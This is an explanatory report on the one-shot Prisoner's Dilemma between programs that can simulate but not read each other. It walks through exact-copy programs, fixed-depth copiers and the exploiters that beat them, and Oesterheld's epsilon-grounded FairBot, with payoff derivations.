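# The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can simulate but not read each other: can anything beat always-defect?

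## The game, the simulator, and what it means to beat always-defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with the game in 1950, and philosophers and economists have since used it to study conflicts between individual and common interests.

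In one variant, each player writes a computer program instead of choosing a move, and the two programs play the single round. A program's move can depend on facts about the other program, so the usual argument for defecting may not hold. If the programs can read each other's code, there is a simple way to sustain cooperation. This report covers a more restrictive case, where neither program can read the other but each can run simulations of the other. In 2009, a user of the forum LessWrong asked whether any program does better under those rules than always-defect, which defects against every opponent without simulating anything.

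### The payoffs

All the worked examples use the same payoff table. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) yields these numbers. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, and Rose would prefer his. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Each ends with 3 if they swap caps and 1 if both keep them. If only one hands over a cap, that person ends with 0 and the other with 4.

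If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if the other player defects, the payoffs are 1 and 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for the other player, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone.

A small formula makes it easier to see what programs might change. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates and q the probability that the other one does. In every cell of the table a player's own cooperation costs that player 1 point and the other's cooperation brings 3, starting from the 1 point of mutual defection. The expected payoff is therefore

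1 − p + 3q,

and this holds even if the two moves are correlated. When people choose moves directly, nothing a player does affects q, and the best p is 0. When they submit programs, q may depend on which program the opponent is facing. Raising p can then pay for itself, provided that each unit of extra cooperation draws more than a third of a unit from the other side. Any program that improves on always-defect has to exploit that dependence somehow.

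### Programs that read code

When programs can read each other's code, one rule creates the dependence: cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to your own, and otherwise defect. Preston McAfee worked this out in an unpublished 1984 article. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) independently presented the same program under the name MIRROR. Later writers often call it CliqueBot, and this report uses the name "exact-copy program". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes it in its literature review as the earliest cooperative solution of this kind, and notes that it also appears in work by Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004).

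A program can test whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, even though the text to compare against would seem to have to include itself. Howard did this with a standard trick from mathematical logic. The program stores a quoted copy of its first half, then checks that the opponent's code consists of that half followed by the same half in quotation marks. The paper's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC.

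*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the definition that the later literature uses. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the choices are programs. Two exact-copy programs form a program equilibrium. If both players submit the program, the texts match and each player scores 3. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by a comma, the exact-copy program defects and the deviator gets at most 1.

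That sensitivity to commas is also the main weakness. Howard pointed out that adding extra spaces to a line of the program produces a new type that cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against the original. If two programmers both want cooperation and have the same idea, their programs will still defect against each other unless they agreed on the exact text beforehand.

Programs that can read each other's code can sustain more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can yield any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves, with or without randomising, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to. In this table, that minimum is 1. The equilibria therefore include one where both players get 3, one where both get 1, and one where a player who always cooperates gets 1 while the other, who cooperates a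 third of the time, gets 3⅔. The programs in the proof again compare text. Each one plays its assigned part if the others have the expected code, and punishes any player whose code differs.

### The 2009 problem

The version of the problem in which programs simulate each other instead of reading each other's code comes from "Re-formalizing PD", which Vladimir Slepnev posted on LessWrong as cousin_it on 28 April 2009. In the first of the post's two scenarios, programs can read each other's source code. Slepnev's proposed solution is less strict than the exact-copy program because it compares only an agreed opening section of the code and lets the rest differ.

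In the second scenario, the programs are opaque. Each program receives a handle on itself and a handle on its opponent, and can only use them by passing them to a simulator. The call simulate(a, b) runs program a against program b and returns a's move. A program may make this call any number of times, with any arguments. It can call simulate(opponent, self) to preview the current game, or run the opponent against a third program that its own author wrote as a test. Simulated programs have the same powers as the real ones, so they may also start simulations.

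Each program also has a random number generator, which Slepnev included so that chains of nested simulations would have some chance of ending. Slepnev also sketched a multi-step candidate program called a "centipede" but did not establish what it could achieve. Unless stated otherwise, every call to the simulator draws fresh random numbers, so two calls with the same arguments can return different moves. A simulated move is therefore a sample of what the opponent might do in the real game, and it may differ from the move the opponent actually makes.

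The rules about running time differ importantly from those in the work on readable programs. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Howard gave each program a fixed allowance of time or steps. Slepnev's post does neither, and cooperation requires only that the whole tree of simulations finishes with probability 1.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give a more formal version of the same restriction in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They call a program "simulationist" if it uses the submitted programs only by running them, and if any other program it runs them against obeys the same restriction. A simulationist program may not, for instance, get around the ban on reading by running its opponent against a helper program that reads. Their version also lets the caller choose the random numbers that the simulated program receives,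 which plain simulate(a, b) does not allow.

### What a simulation cannot establish

The exact-copy program has no direct counterpart among opaque programs, because they cannot read each other's text to compare it. A program could instead compare behaviour, by running the opponent many times and cooperating if it always does what a trustworthy program would do. However, no finite number of runs can prove that the opponent always behaves this way.

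The program always-cooperate cooperates with every opponent without simulating anything. A second program also cooperates, except that in each game it defects with probability one in ten million. A single observed defection would distinguish the two, but a tester who runs the second program a million times has about a 90% chance of seeing only cooperation. After ten million runs that chance is still about 37%, and the tester needs about 46 million runs for a 99% chance of seeing at least one defection. The second program's author can then lower the defection rate to one in a trillion, which raises the number of runs needed to about 4.6 trillion.

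By the payoff formula, a defection this rare gains its author only one ten-millionth of a point per game, and the other player loses three times that. It still matters because the exact-copy equilibrium depends on punishing every departure from the agreed program, however slight, with a drop from 3 points to 1. A tester who relies on samples will usually miss a slight enough departure, and its author keeps the gain.

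Randomness is only part of the difficulty, because a program may also behave one way against every test program anyone has thought of and differently against the next one. Comparing two programs' texts settles how they behave against all possible opponents at once, while simulation examines one pairing at a time. But a program can simulate its opponent playing against it, and the result comes from the same distribution as the opponent's real move, since the opponent cannot tell a perfect simulation from the actual game. If the simulations finish, an opaque program can therefore learn what its opponent tends to do against it, to any desired accuracy short of certainty, without learning which program it faces.

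### Four meanings of "better"

Slepnev asked for a program "better" than always-defect, and the word has several reasonable readings. No program can outscore always-defect in a single match, because a player's score minus the opponent's is 4(q − p) and always-defect has p = 0. What matters is how many points a program collects, and a program can do well on that measure without outscoring its opponents. Howard noted that tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won nearly all of Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated game on total points, although it can never win an individual contest.

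The most demanding reading is weak dominance. A program weakly dominates always-defect if it scores at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. If such a program existed, nobody would have a reason to submit always-defect, whatever they believed about the other side. The condition is hard to meet because "every opponent" includes perverse programs as well as sensible ones. Even with readable code, the exact-copy program doesn't meet it. It scores the same as always-defect against most opponents, and against a copy of itself it scores 3 where always-defect would score 1. But against a program that cooperates only with always-defect, it scores 1 and always-defect scores 4.

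Program equilibrium is a weaker standard. The question here is whether some pair of programs gives both players more than the 1 point they get from mutual defection, and gives neither a reason to submit something else. The exact-copy program meets this standard when both players submit it, with 3 points each. But the equilibrium guarantees a player nothing if the other doesn't submit the matching program, and it doesn't explain how two players would settle on that pair.

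A third reading is whether a newcomer can grow among always-defect programs in a large population where programs meet at random and the more successful ones leave more copies. If exact-copy programs make up a share x of such a population, they average 1 + 2x points per game, because they get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else. Always-defect gets 1 in every game. At a share of 1% the newcomers average 1.02, so they grow, slowly at first. They can grow from such a small share because they lose nothing when they meet a defector. A newcomer that loses even a little in those meetings will shrink if it is rare enough, and needs either a larger starting share or some way of meeting its own kind more often. Howard asked the reverse question, whether a population of exact-copy programs could hold off a small group of invaders, and concluded that it could. A program might be able to hold off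 invaders but still be unable to grow from a small share among defectors.

Finally, beating always-defect can mean winning a tournament, in which every entry plays every other and the highest total wins. Howard imagined a field of five always-defect programs and five exact-copy programs. With Howard's payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each defector collects 9 points and each exact-copy program 13. With the payoff table used here, the totals are 9 and 17. The result depends on the other entries. In a field of one always-defect program and nine always-cooperate programs, always-defect wins with 36 points to each always-cooperate program's 24.

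A pair of always-defect programs is still an equilibrium when programs are opaque and have a simulator, just as it is when code is readable. If the opponent submits always-defect, then q is 0 no matter what program one submits in reply, and the payoff is 1 − p, which is at most 1. Any program that defects against always-defect is therefore a best reply to it, and always-defect is one such program. It remains open what other outcomes the simulator makes possible.

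## Why mutual simulation does not end, and why deterministic remedies fail

The obvious program to try calls simulate(opponent, self) to simulate its opponent's game against it, then makes the same move. If the simulation always returned a move, the opponent would have a good reason to cooperate. An opponent that cooperates with probability p would receive cooperation with the same probability, so its expected payoff would be 1 − p + 3p = 1 + 2p. This is highest at p = 1, where both players score 3.

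In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, one of the three researchers behind the "simulationist" definition, pointed out that copying would work if one player submitted a copier first and the other then chose a reply, because the second player would do best to cooperate. The problem arises when both players submit copiers.

### The copier against its copy

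When two copies of a simulating program, A and B, play each other, A calls simulate(B, A) to find B's move. The simulated B runs the same code, so it calls simulate(A, B). The A inside that simulation calls simulate(B, A) again, and so on. Each simulation waits for the result of the one inside it, and because there is no innermost simulation, neither program ever makes a move. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the same regress.

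A deterministic program that always simulates its current pairing before returning a move never finishes a game against a copy of itself, whatever it does with the result of the simulation. Suppose the game did finish after T steps, counting the steps inside simulations. Those steps would include a complete run of the same game, which would also take T steps because the programs are deterministic. The outer program would need at least one more step to return its move, so T would be at least T + 1, which is impossible.

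Random numbers do not help by themselves. If a program uses them but still simulates the current pairing every time, no run can finish, because the shortest finished run would have to contain an even shorter finished run of the same game. The chain of simulations can end only if the program sometimes acts without simulating the current pairing. A deterministic program does the same thing each time it meets the same opponent, so it cannot skip the simulation only some of the time. If it finishes against its copy, it has never simulated that game to the end.

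Requiring every program to finish against its own copy does not guarantee that any two of them finish against each other. Slepnev conjectured that it would in the comments on the 2009 post, but another commenter found a counterexample. One program is always-defect. The other cooperates half the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent repeatedly until the simulated opponent cooperates. This second program finishes with probability 1 against its own copy, but runs forever half the time against always-defect.

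A deterministic program can still either simulate its opponent against other programs or start simulating the current pairing and stop before the end. Each of the three remedies below does one of these. They are the ones most people would try first, but their failure doesn't prove that every deterministic program must fail.

### Copying to a fixed depth

One way to make the chain finite is to number the copiers. Let P0 always cooperate, and for n ≥ 1 let Pn copy the move its opponent makes against P(n−1). P1, for example, copies the move its opponent makes against P0. None of these fixed-depth copiers simulates the pairing it is actually in.

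When P2 meets a copy of itself, it calls simulate(P2, P1). The simulated P2 faces P1, so it calls simulate(P1, P1). That leads to simulate(P1, P0) and finally to simulate(P0, P0), where P0 cooperates without simulating anything. The answer passes back up the chain, and P2 cooperates. In general, Pn needs 2n simulations to cooperate with its copy.

The two players don't have to choose the same depth. With each call, the sum of the two programs' depths falls by one, so the chain always reaches P0, and every fixed-depth copier cooperates with every other. All except P0 also defect against always-defect, so they score 1 point against it, as always-defect would. In these respects they improve on the exact-copy program, which requires the players to agree on a text.

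But they don't form a program equilibrium. To score 4 against Pn, a deviator has to cooperate with P(n−1), which is the test Pn runs, and defect against Pn itself. Always-defect scores 4 against P0, which runs no test. Against P1, the deviator must cooperate with always-cooperate but defect against P1. It can't read its opponent's code to tell them apart, but it can run its opponent against always-defect. Always-cooperate cooperates there and P1 defects, so the deviator only has to copy that move.

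The same construction works at every depth. Let E1 be always-defect, and let En copy the move its opponent makes against E(n−1). The table shows each P program's move against the first four E programs.

| | Against E1 | Against E2 | Against E3 | Against E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P0** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **P1** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **P2** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
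| **P3** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The pattern continues because Pm, when facing En, copies En's move against P(m−1), which is itself a copy of P(m−1)'s move against E(n−1), so lowering both numbers by one doesn't change the move. Repeating this leads either to P0, which cooperates, or to a deeper P program that faces always-defect and therefore defects. So Pm cooperates with En if m is less than n, and otherwise defects.

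Pn therefore defects against En, while P(n−1) cooperates. E(n+1) simulates its opponent against En and copies the opponent's move, so it defects when it meets Pn. Pn simulates E(n+1) against P(n−1). E(n+1) cooperates in that simulation, so Pn cooperates in the real game. E(n+1) scores 4 and Pn scores 0. Because a player gains by switching from Pn to E(n+1), two copies of Pn are not a program equilibrium for any n.

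The exploiters are fixed-depth copiers too. They differ only in that their chains end in always-defect instead of always-cooperate, so they all defect against each other. If both players start with P5 and both switch to E6 hoping to score 4, each scores 1.

An exploiter also has to match its opponent's depth exactly. E3, which exploits P2, scores 3 against P0 and P1, because both sides cooperate. Against P3 or anything deeper, both sides defect and it scores 1. No program can exploit two neighbouring depths, because it must cooperate with P4 to exploit P5, but defect against P4 to exploit P4. Deviating always raises a program's score if the opponent's depth is known, but may lower it if the depth is guessed wrong.

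### The comparison with a known last round

Something similar happens when two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kovarik and colleagues note that in a game of 100 rounds, the only Nash equilibrium is to defect in every round.

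The levels of a fixed-depth copier correspond to the rounds of a repeated game. P0's unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the real move to the last. The exploiter E(n+1) gains against Pn by cooperating at every level except the last, just as a player in the repeated game would gain by defecting only in the final round.

This result concerns equilibrium, and people may behave differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the subjects in Flood and Dresher's repeated game did not play the equilibrium strategy of unconditional defection. But the exploiters are enough to rule out a program equilibrium.

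Kovarik and colleagues find the same limit in a related setting, where a device shows both players a joint simulation of their game before they move. If the simulated players have no device of their own, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. A player who has watched the simulation must be in the real game, so their move can no longer influence the other player's.

Adding more levels does not help if the number is fixed. A device that always runs three nested simulations leaves the players with a game equivalent to the original single round. Another device sometimes stops early, with an 80% chance of going down each further level, up to a limit of three. The game is then equivalent to four repeated rounds that count for 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 51.2% of the payoff. The players now have some reason to care about the earlier rounds, but there is still a known last round. In the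 Prisoner's Dilemma they defect in that round and, reasoning backward, in every earlier one.

### Testing the opponent against a fixed program

A probe is a simulation of the opponent against a fixed test program. In *A failed solution to open-source game theory* (LessWrong, 19 August 2026), Richard Willis tried to base cooperation on a probe that tests for a general property of the opponent, which would avoid long chains of simulations. Willis calls an opponent "nice" if it will not defect against a program that it predicts will cooperate. A program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against the rest would itself be nice. Willis hoped that a population of such programs would recognise one another and cooperate, while anyone who switched to an exploitative program would meet defection.

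Willis's first attempt, NiceProbeSimulator, simulates the opponent against always-cooperate. It cooperates in the real game if the opponent cooperates in the simulation, and defects otherwise. This is the same program as P1, so E2 exploits it.

Willis found a different exploiter. It runs its opponent with no program in the other player's place and copies the resulting move. Always-cooperate ignores the other player and cooperates, so the exploiter cooperates with it and passes the probe. NiceProbeSimulator needs another program to simulate, so it crashes, and the exploiter defects in response.

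The simulator could block this trick by rejecting calls with a missing player. Willis concluded that such patches would not help, because an opponent can always distinguish the real game from a test against a "naive" program, meaning one that ignores whom it is playing. Willis was writing about programs that can read each other's code, which can easily identify each other. E2 shows that programs can also do this with only a simulator.

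The conclusion holds for any deterministic program whose only tests are against naive programs that always make the same move. Such a program must cooperate with some opponents and defect against others, or its tests would be pointless. A deviator can be written to include one opponent of each kind and simulate whatever it faces against both. If the two moves differ, the deviator is facing the real program, and it defects. If they are the same, it may be facing a test, and it makes whatever move passes. Adding more naive test programs doesn't change this, since each makes the same move against both opponents.

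A subtler test program would respond to its opponent, as the deeper copiers do. P2, for example, tests its opponent against P1, which is not naive. The program that exploits P2 needs more simulations than E2 does, but it can still distinguish P1 from P2. To prevent this, a test program would have to respond to every opponent exactly as the real program does.

### Limits on time or steps

The remaining remedy is to simulate the current pairing but stop after a certain time or number of steps. The chain then has to end, and the outcome depends on the move a program makes when it reaches that limit.

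Suppose a copier runs each simulation for at most 1,000 steps and plays a default move if the simulation hasn't finished. When it meets its copy, the simulated copy starts a simulation of its own a few steps later. The outer program therefore always reaches its limit before the simulated copy does, and plays its default. The other real program does the same.

If the default is to defect, the two copies defect against each other and score 1 each. Giving one of them more time doesn't fix this. A copier with a limit of 2,000 steps can wait for one with a limit of 1,000, but the other program times out and defects, so the first copier defects too.

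If the default is to cooperate, the copies score 3 each. But any program that idles for 1,000 steps and then defects scores 4 against a copy.

A commenter on the 2009 post described a similar stalling problem, in which every player must decide after S steps and one opponent's move can only be found by running it for exactly S steps. A program that simulates this opponent has no steps left to use the result. Others replied that the simulating program should then just defect, and that a program that looks like a permanent defector gains nothing by being clever. That reply deals well with deliberate stalling, but it helps less when two programs that would otherwise cooperate both need a lot of time, since they will also defect against each other.

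BudgetBot, an example from Willis, has the same weakness. It simulates its opponent's game against it for up to one second, copies the resulting move if there is one, and defects if time runs out. Willis set it against a second attempt at detecting niceness, a program that edits a copy of the opponent's code. The program replaces any simulation of the current game with "cooperate", then checks whether the opponent could still defect. The edited BudgetBot has nothing slow to run, so it passes the check and the program cooperates. In the real game, BudgetBot's simulation may take more than a second, and it then defects and scores 4 to the program's 0.

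Opaque programs can't edit each other's code, but Willis noted the more general problem that any program with limited resources may fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses. BudgetBot was not designed to exploit anyone, and an opponent that was better at detecting exploitative programs would still lose to it.

A commenter on Willis's post suggested giving each program an allowance of computing steps, called "gas". A program that runs a simulation gives part of its gas to the simulated program, which can pass on part of its share in turn. Each program in the chain therefore has less gas than the one simulating it and can stop in time to return an answer, so the outer program no longer gives up first.

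It also turns the copier back into a fixed-depth copier. Say the starting allowance is 1,000 steps and each copier keeps 10 for itself. The chain can then contain at most 100 programs, and the last of them has to choose a move without simulating. If it cooperates, all the copiers above it cooperate too. A deviator can exploit the copier without any of the tests that the E programs use. It defects if it has the full 1,000 steps and cooperates if it has fewer. The copier simulates it with 990 steps, so the simulated deviator cooperates. The copier then cooperates in the real game, where the deviator has all 1,000 steps and defects.

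The organisers could try to hide the size of the allowance. Players might work out a fixed amount, so the organisers should draw it at random. The game would then involve randomness even if the programs were deterministic.

### Hiding the depth

Drawing the depth at random can make fixed-depth copiers work, provided each author draws it before submitting a program. In a scheme Oesterheld described in the interview with Filan, a player chooses at random among P0, which always cooperates; P1, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with P0; and so on up the hierarchy. An opponent that meets P0 then has a reason not to exploit it, because the meeting may be a simulation run by a program higher up.

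By the payoff formula, an opponent that cooperates with Pm loses 1 point if Pm is the program actually submitted. It gains 3 points if the submitted program is P(m+1), which runs the opponent against Pm and copies the result. The opponent therefore does at least as well by cooperating with Pm if P(m+1) is at least a third as likely as Pm. If this holds at every depth, no program can average more than 3 points against the mixture, and any fixed-depth copier gets exactly 3. Two players who both draw their programs from such a mixture are in equilibrium.

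A mixture meets the condition if it chooses P0 half the time, P1 a quarter of the time, P2 an eighth of the time, and so on. Always-defect averages 2.5 points against it, scoring 4 against P0 and 1 against every other program. The exploiter E2 averages 2.75. No mixture with a maximum depth can meet the condition, because no program sits above the deepest one to reward cooperation with it.

Putting the draw inside a single program fails because an opponent can distinguish that program from each of the copiers it uses as tests. The combined program would pick a depth at random and then act as the copier of that depth. Against always-defect, P0 always cooperates and the deeper copiers always defect, but the combined program, with the halving odds above, cooperates half the time. A deviator can therefore run its opponent against always-defect ten times, defect if the results vary, and cooperate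 otherwise. It cooperates with every fixed-depth copier, so it passes whichever test the combined program picks. In the real game it defects about 99.8% of the time and averages 3.998 points.

A single program can avoid this problem by simulating how its opponent plays against it, so that the opponent faces the same program in the simulation and in the real game. The program then needs another way to end the chain of simulations. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) ends it by having the program, with some small probability, cooperate without running a simulation.

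## Cooperate at random, otherwise copy

Oesterheld's program is the ε-grounded FairBot. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for a probability that the program's author fixes in advance, such as 0.1. Using Slepnev's simulator, the whole program is:

```
with probability ε:
    return Cooperate
otherwise:
    return simulate(opponent, self)
```

With ε = 0.1, the program cooperates without simulating one time in ten. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. The first branch is the grounding, which allows a chain of simulations to end.

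Programs in *Robust program equilibrium* can read each other's code, but the ε-grounded FairBot never does. It needs a random number generator, handles on itself and its opponent, and one call to the simulator, all of which Slepnev's rules for opaque programs provide. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a hard-to-interpret opponent may be impossible, but the bot only has to run it.

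The opponent's ability to read doesn't matter either, because the results below hold against every program the other player might submit, including those that read code.

### Why two copies finish and cooperate

Suppose A and B are both ε-grounded FairBots. With probability ε, A cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates B, which draws its own random number and either cooperates at once or simulates A, and so on. The chain reaches n simulations only if n programs in a row simulate instead of cooperating at once, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, although no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough.

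The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating anything. The program that simulated it copies that move, and each program above does the same, up to the real A, which cooperates. B runs a separate chain with its own random numbers and cooperates for the same reason.

The chain contains exactly n simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a geometric distribution, with a mean of (1 − ε)/ε.

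| ε | Mean number of simulations | Median | At least 99% of chains need no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 99 | 68 | 458 |
| **0.1** | 9 | 6 | 43 |
| **2/3** | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

These figures are for one of the two real programs. Each runs its own chain, so a whole game takes 18 simulations on average when ε is 0.1 and 198 when it is 0.01.

The two players don't have to choose the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows any two values from 0 to 2/3, as long as they are not both 0. One player can therefore submit the plain copier (ε = 0), which never finishes against its own copy. Against a grounded program with ε = 0.1, the copier finishes after 19 simulations on average and cooperates. The wording of the code makes no difference, since neither program reads the other's code.

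When code is readable, the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with some programs that work differently. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead its opponent to cooperate. This is easy to prove about the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies. A stricter program, PrudentBot, also requires proof that its opponent would defect against always-defect with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 95%, a bot with ε = 0.01 passes. A bot with ε = 0.1 would defect only 90% of the time, so PrudentBot defects against it.

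### When cooperation is the best reply

Let p be the probability that some program cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. The bot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a simulated run of the program, which cooperates with the same probability p as in the real game. The bot's total probability of cooperating is

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The payoff formula 1 − p + 3q then gives the other program's expected payoff:

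1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with p, so the best reply is to cooperate every time and score 3. At exactly 2/3, every p gives 3. Above 2/3, the bot cooperates at random so often that defecting scores more. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3.

| ε | Payoff from always defecting against the bot | Payoff from always cooperating with it |
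|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 1.03 | 3 |
| **0.1** | 1.3 | 3 |
| **2/3** | 3 | 3 |

A more intuitive way to get the limit of 2/3 is to compare what a deviator loses and gains by cooperating. The deviator makes one real move per game, and with probability 1 − ε the bot also simulates the deviator and copies its move. Cooperating in the real game loses the deviator 1 point, and cooperating in the simulation gains it 3. The deviator can't tell the two apart, so it has to behave the same way in both. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means ε is at most 2/3.

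The ε-grounded FairBot solves a problem with adapting the exact-copy program, which is that a tester relying on samples would usually miss a very rare defection. The bot takes at most one sample and copies the result, so it doesn't need to detect rare defections. Suppose its opponent defects once in ten million games and ε is 0.1. The opponent gains 1 point each time it defects. But the bot copies a simulated defection 0.9 times as often as the opponent actually defects, and the opponent loses 3 points each time the bot does so. On average, the opponent loses 2.7 points for every point it gains.

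The punishment is also in proportion to the offence. An opponent that defects 5% of the time scores 2.915 instead of 3, whereas it would score 1 or less against the exact-copy program. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said it was generally unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent for defecting slightly more often. Copying is one simple answer, and it is severe enough in this game.

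Recognising the bot doesn't help a deviator. One deviator from the previous section defects if ten runs of its opponent against always-defect give varying results. Against the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, it gets varying results about 65% of the time, so it cooperates in only 35% of games and averages 1.89. With 100 runs, it recognises the bot almost every time, and its average falls to 1.3. This is because the deviator that the bot simulates runs the same tests, also recognises the bot and defects, and the bot copies that defection.

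Programs that exploit fixed-depth copiers do badly for the same reason. E2 scores 4 against P1, but against this bot it cooperates only 10% of the time and averages 1.47.

A deviator might also run forever. Oesterheld assumes either that every program halts or that a program that doesn't halt gets a default move, such as defection. If the default is defection, hanging is no better than defecting, because the bot's simulation of the deviator also hangs and the bot defects, just as it would if it copied a defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* leaves the payoffs undefined in such cases and compares only programs that halt against each other with probability 1.

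### Other payoff tables

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Suppose a deviator defects with probability x. The bot then defects with probability (1 − ε)x, independently of the deviator's real move, because it copies a separate simulated run. Multiplying out the four possible outcomes shows that, compared with the R points it would get by always cooperating, the deviator loses

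x[(1 − ε)(R − S) − (T − R) − (1 − ε)x(R + P − S − T)].

Cooperation is a best reply if the part in square brackets is never negative. That part changes along a straight line as x goes from 0 to 1, so it is enough to check the two ends:

- Defecting very rarely doesn't pay if ε is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
- Defecting every time doesn't pay if ε is at most (R − P)/(T − P).

The smaller of these two numbers is the limit. With the payoffs used here, both are 2/3.

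Many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma give 5 points instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator. The two numbers are then 1/3 and 1/2, so ε can be at most 1/3. With ε = 0.4, always defecting would earn only 2.6 points, but a deviator that defected one time in six would earn about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Checking only that always-defect earns less than 3 would miss this deviation.

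For some payoff tables, no positive ε works. If defecting against a cooperator scores 7, an opponent who rarely defects gains 4 points from each defection and loses only 3 when the bot copies it. Even a bot that copied every time would not deter these defections. In that game, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points each, so steady cooperation no longer gives them the highest joint score.

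The same limit appears in work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Generous tit-for-tat copies its opponent's cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* sets at the smaller of the same two numbers. The ε-grounded FairBot responds to its opponent in the same way, because its probability of cooperating, ε + (1 − ε)p, equals p + ε(1 − p), the probability of cooperating if it copied every cooperation and forgave each defection with probability ε.

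### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit-for-tat. The grounding branch corresponds to the first round, when tit-for-tat cooperates because it has no earlier move to copy. The simulated move corresponds to the opponent's move in the previous round.

Other strategies for repeated games can also become programs, as long as they respond only to the opponent's last move. Call such a strategy π. It consists of an opening move and a response to each move the opponent might make, and either may involve chance. The ε-grounded π-bot is:

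```
with probability ε:
    return π's opening move
otherwise:
    return π's response to simulate(opponent, self)
```

Oesterheld proved in *Robust program equilibrium* that programs built this way inherit properties of the underlying strategy. A calculation with tit-for-tat shows how. Imagine a repeated game that stops after each round with probability ε, so that it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Tit-for-tat faces an opponent that cooperates with probability p in every round, whatever has happened before. In the first round, tit-for-tat cooperates and the opponent expects 4 − p points. In each later round, tit-for-tat cooperates with probability p and the opponent expects 1 + 2p. There are (1 − ε)/ε later rounds on average, so the opponent's expected total is

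(4 − p) + (1 + 2p)(1 − ε)/ε.

Dividing by the average number of rounds gives 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε), which is what the opponent would earn in one round against the ε-grounded FairBot.

The two results agree because the π-bot makes π's opening move with probability ε, and first rounds make up the same fraction ε of all rounds played in the repeated game. The same calculation therefore works for other strategies of this kind and for other two-player games.

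So no program can earn more against a π-bot than the best repeated-game strategy's expected total score against π divided by the average number of rounds. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in one round loses a player 1 point and gains 3 in the next round, if there is one. There is a next round with probability 1 − ε, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when ε is at most 2/3. A player can then average at most 3 points per round against tit-for-tat, so a program can earn at most 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot.

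The ε-grounded FairBot also shares weaknesses with tit-for-tat. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of exploitability, which is how far an opponent can outscore a strategy. An opponent that always defects gets ahead of tit-for-tat in the first round and stays ahead by the same amount. It also outscores the ε-grounded FairBot, by an average of 4ε points.

The outcome depends on which move the program makes at random. Suppose it defects with probability ε and otherwise copies the other program's move. When two such programs play each other, they also finish with probability 1, but the last program in the chain defects, every program above copies the defection, and both players score 1. This is not an equilibrium if ε is small. With ε = 0.1, a player who switched to always-cooperate would score 2.7, because the other program would copy its cooperation 90% of the time.

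If this program meets an ε-grounded FairBot, the result depends on which of them stops the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.1 for both, the FairBot cooperates about 53% of the time and averages 1.89 points, while the other program cooperates about 47% of the time and averages 2.11. In a repeated game, the corresponding strategies would take turns defecting, each copying the other's previous move.

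In games with more than two moves, π can do more than copy. Oesterheld suggested a strategy that is always slightly more cooperative than its opponent, in the hope that the two gradually reach a good outcome. Filan suggested that π could instead respond to an opponent that won't play its part in a good equilibrium by punishing it, or by choosing a move that protects π whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld thought punishment was probably enough to determine which equilibria are possible, although a robust program might sometimes move towards cooperation as well.

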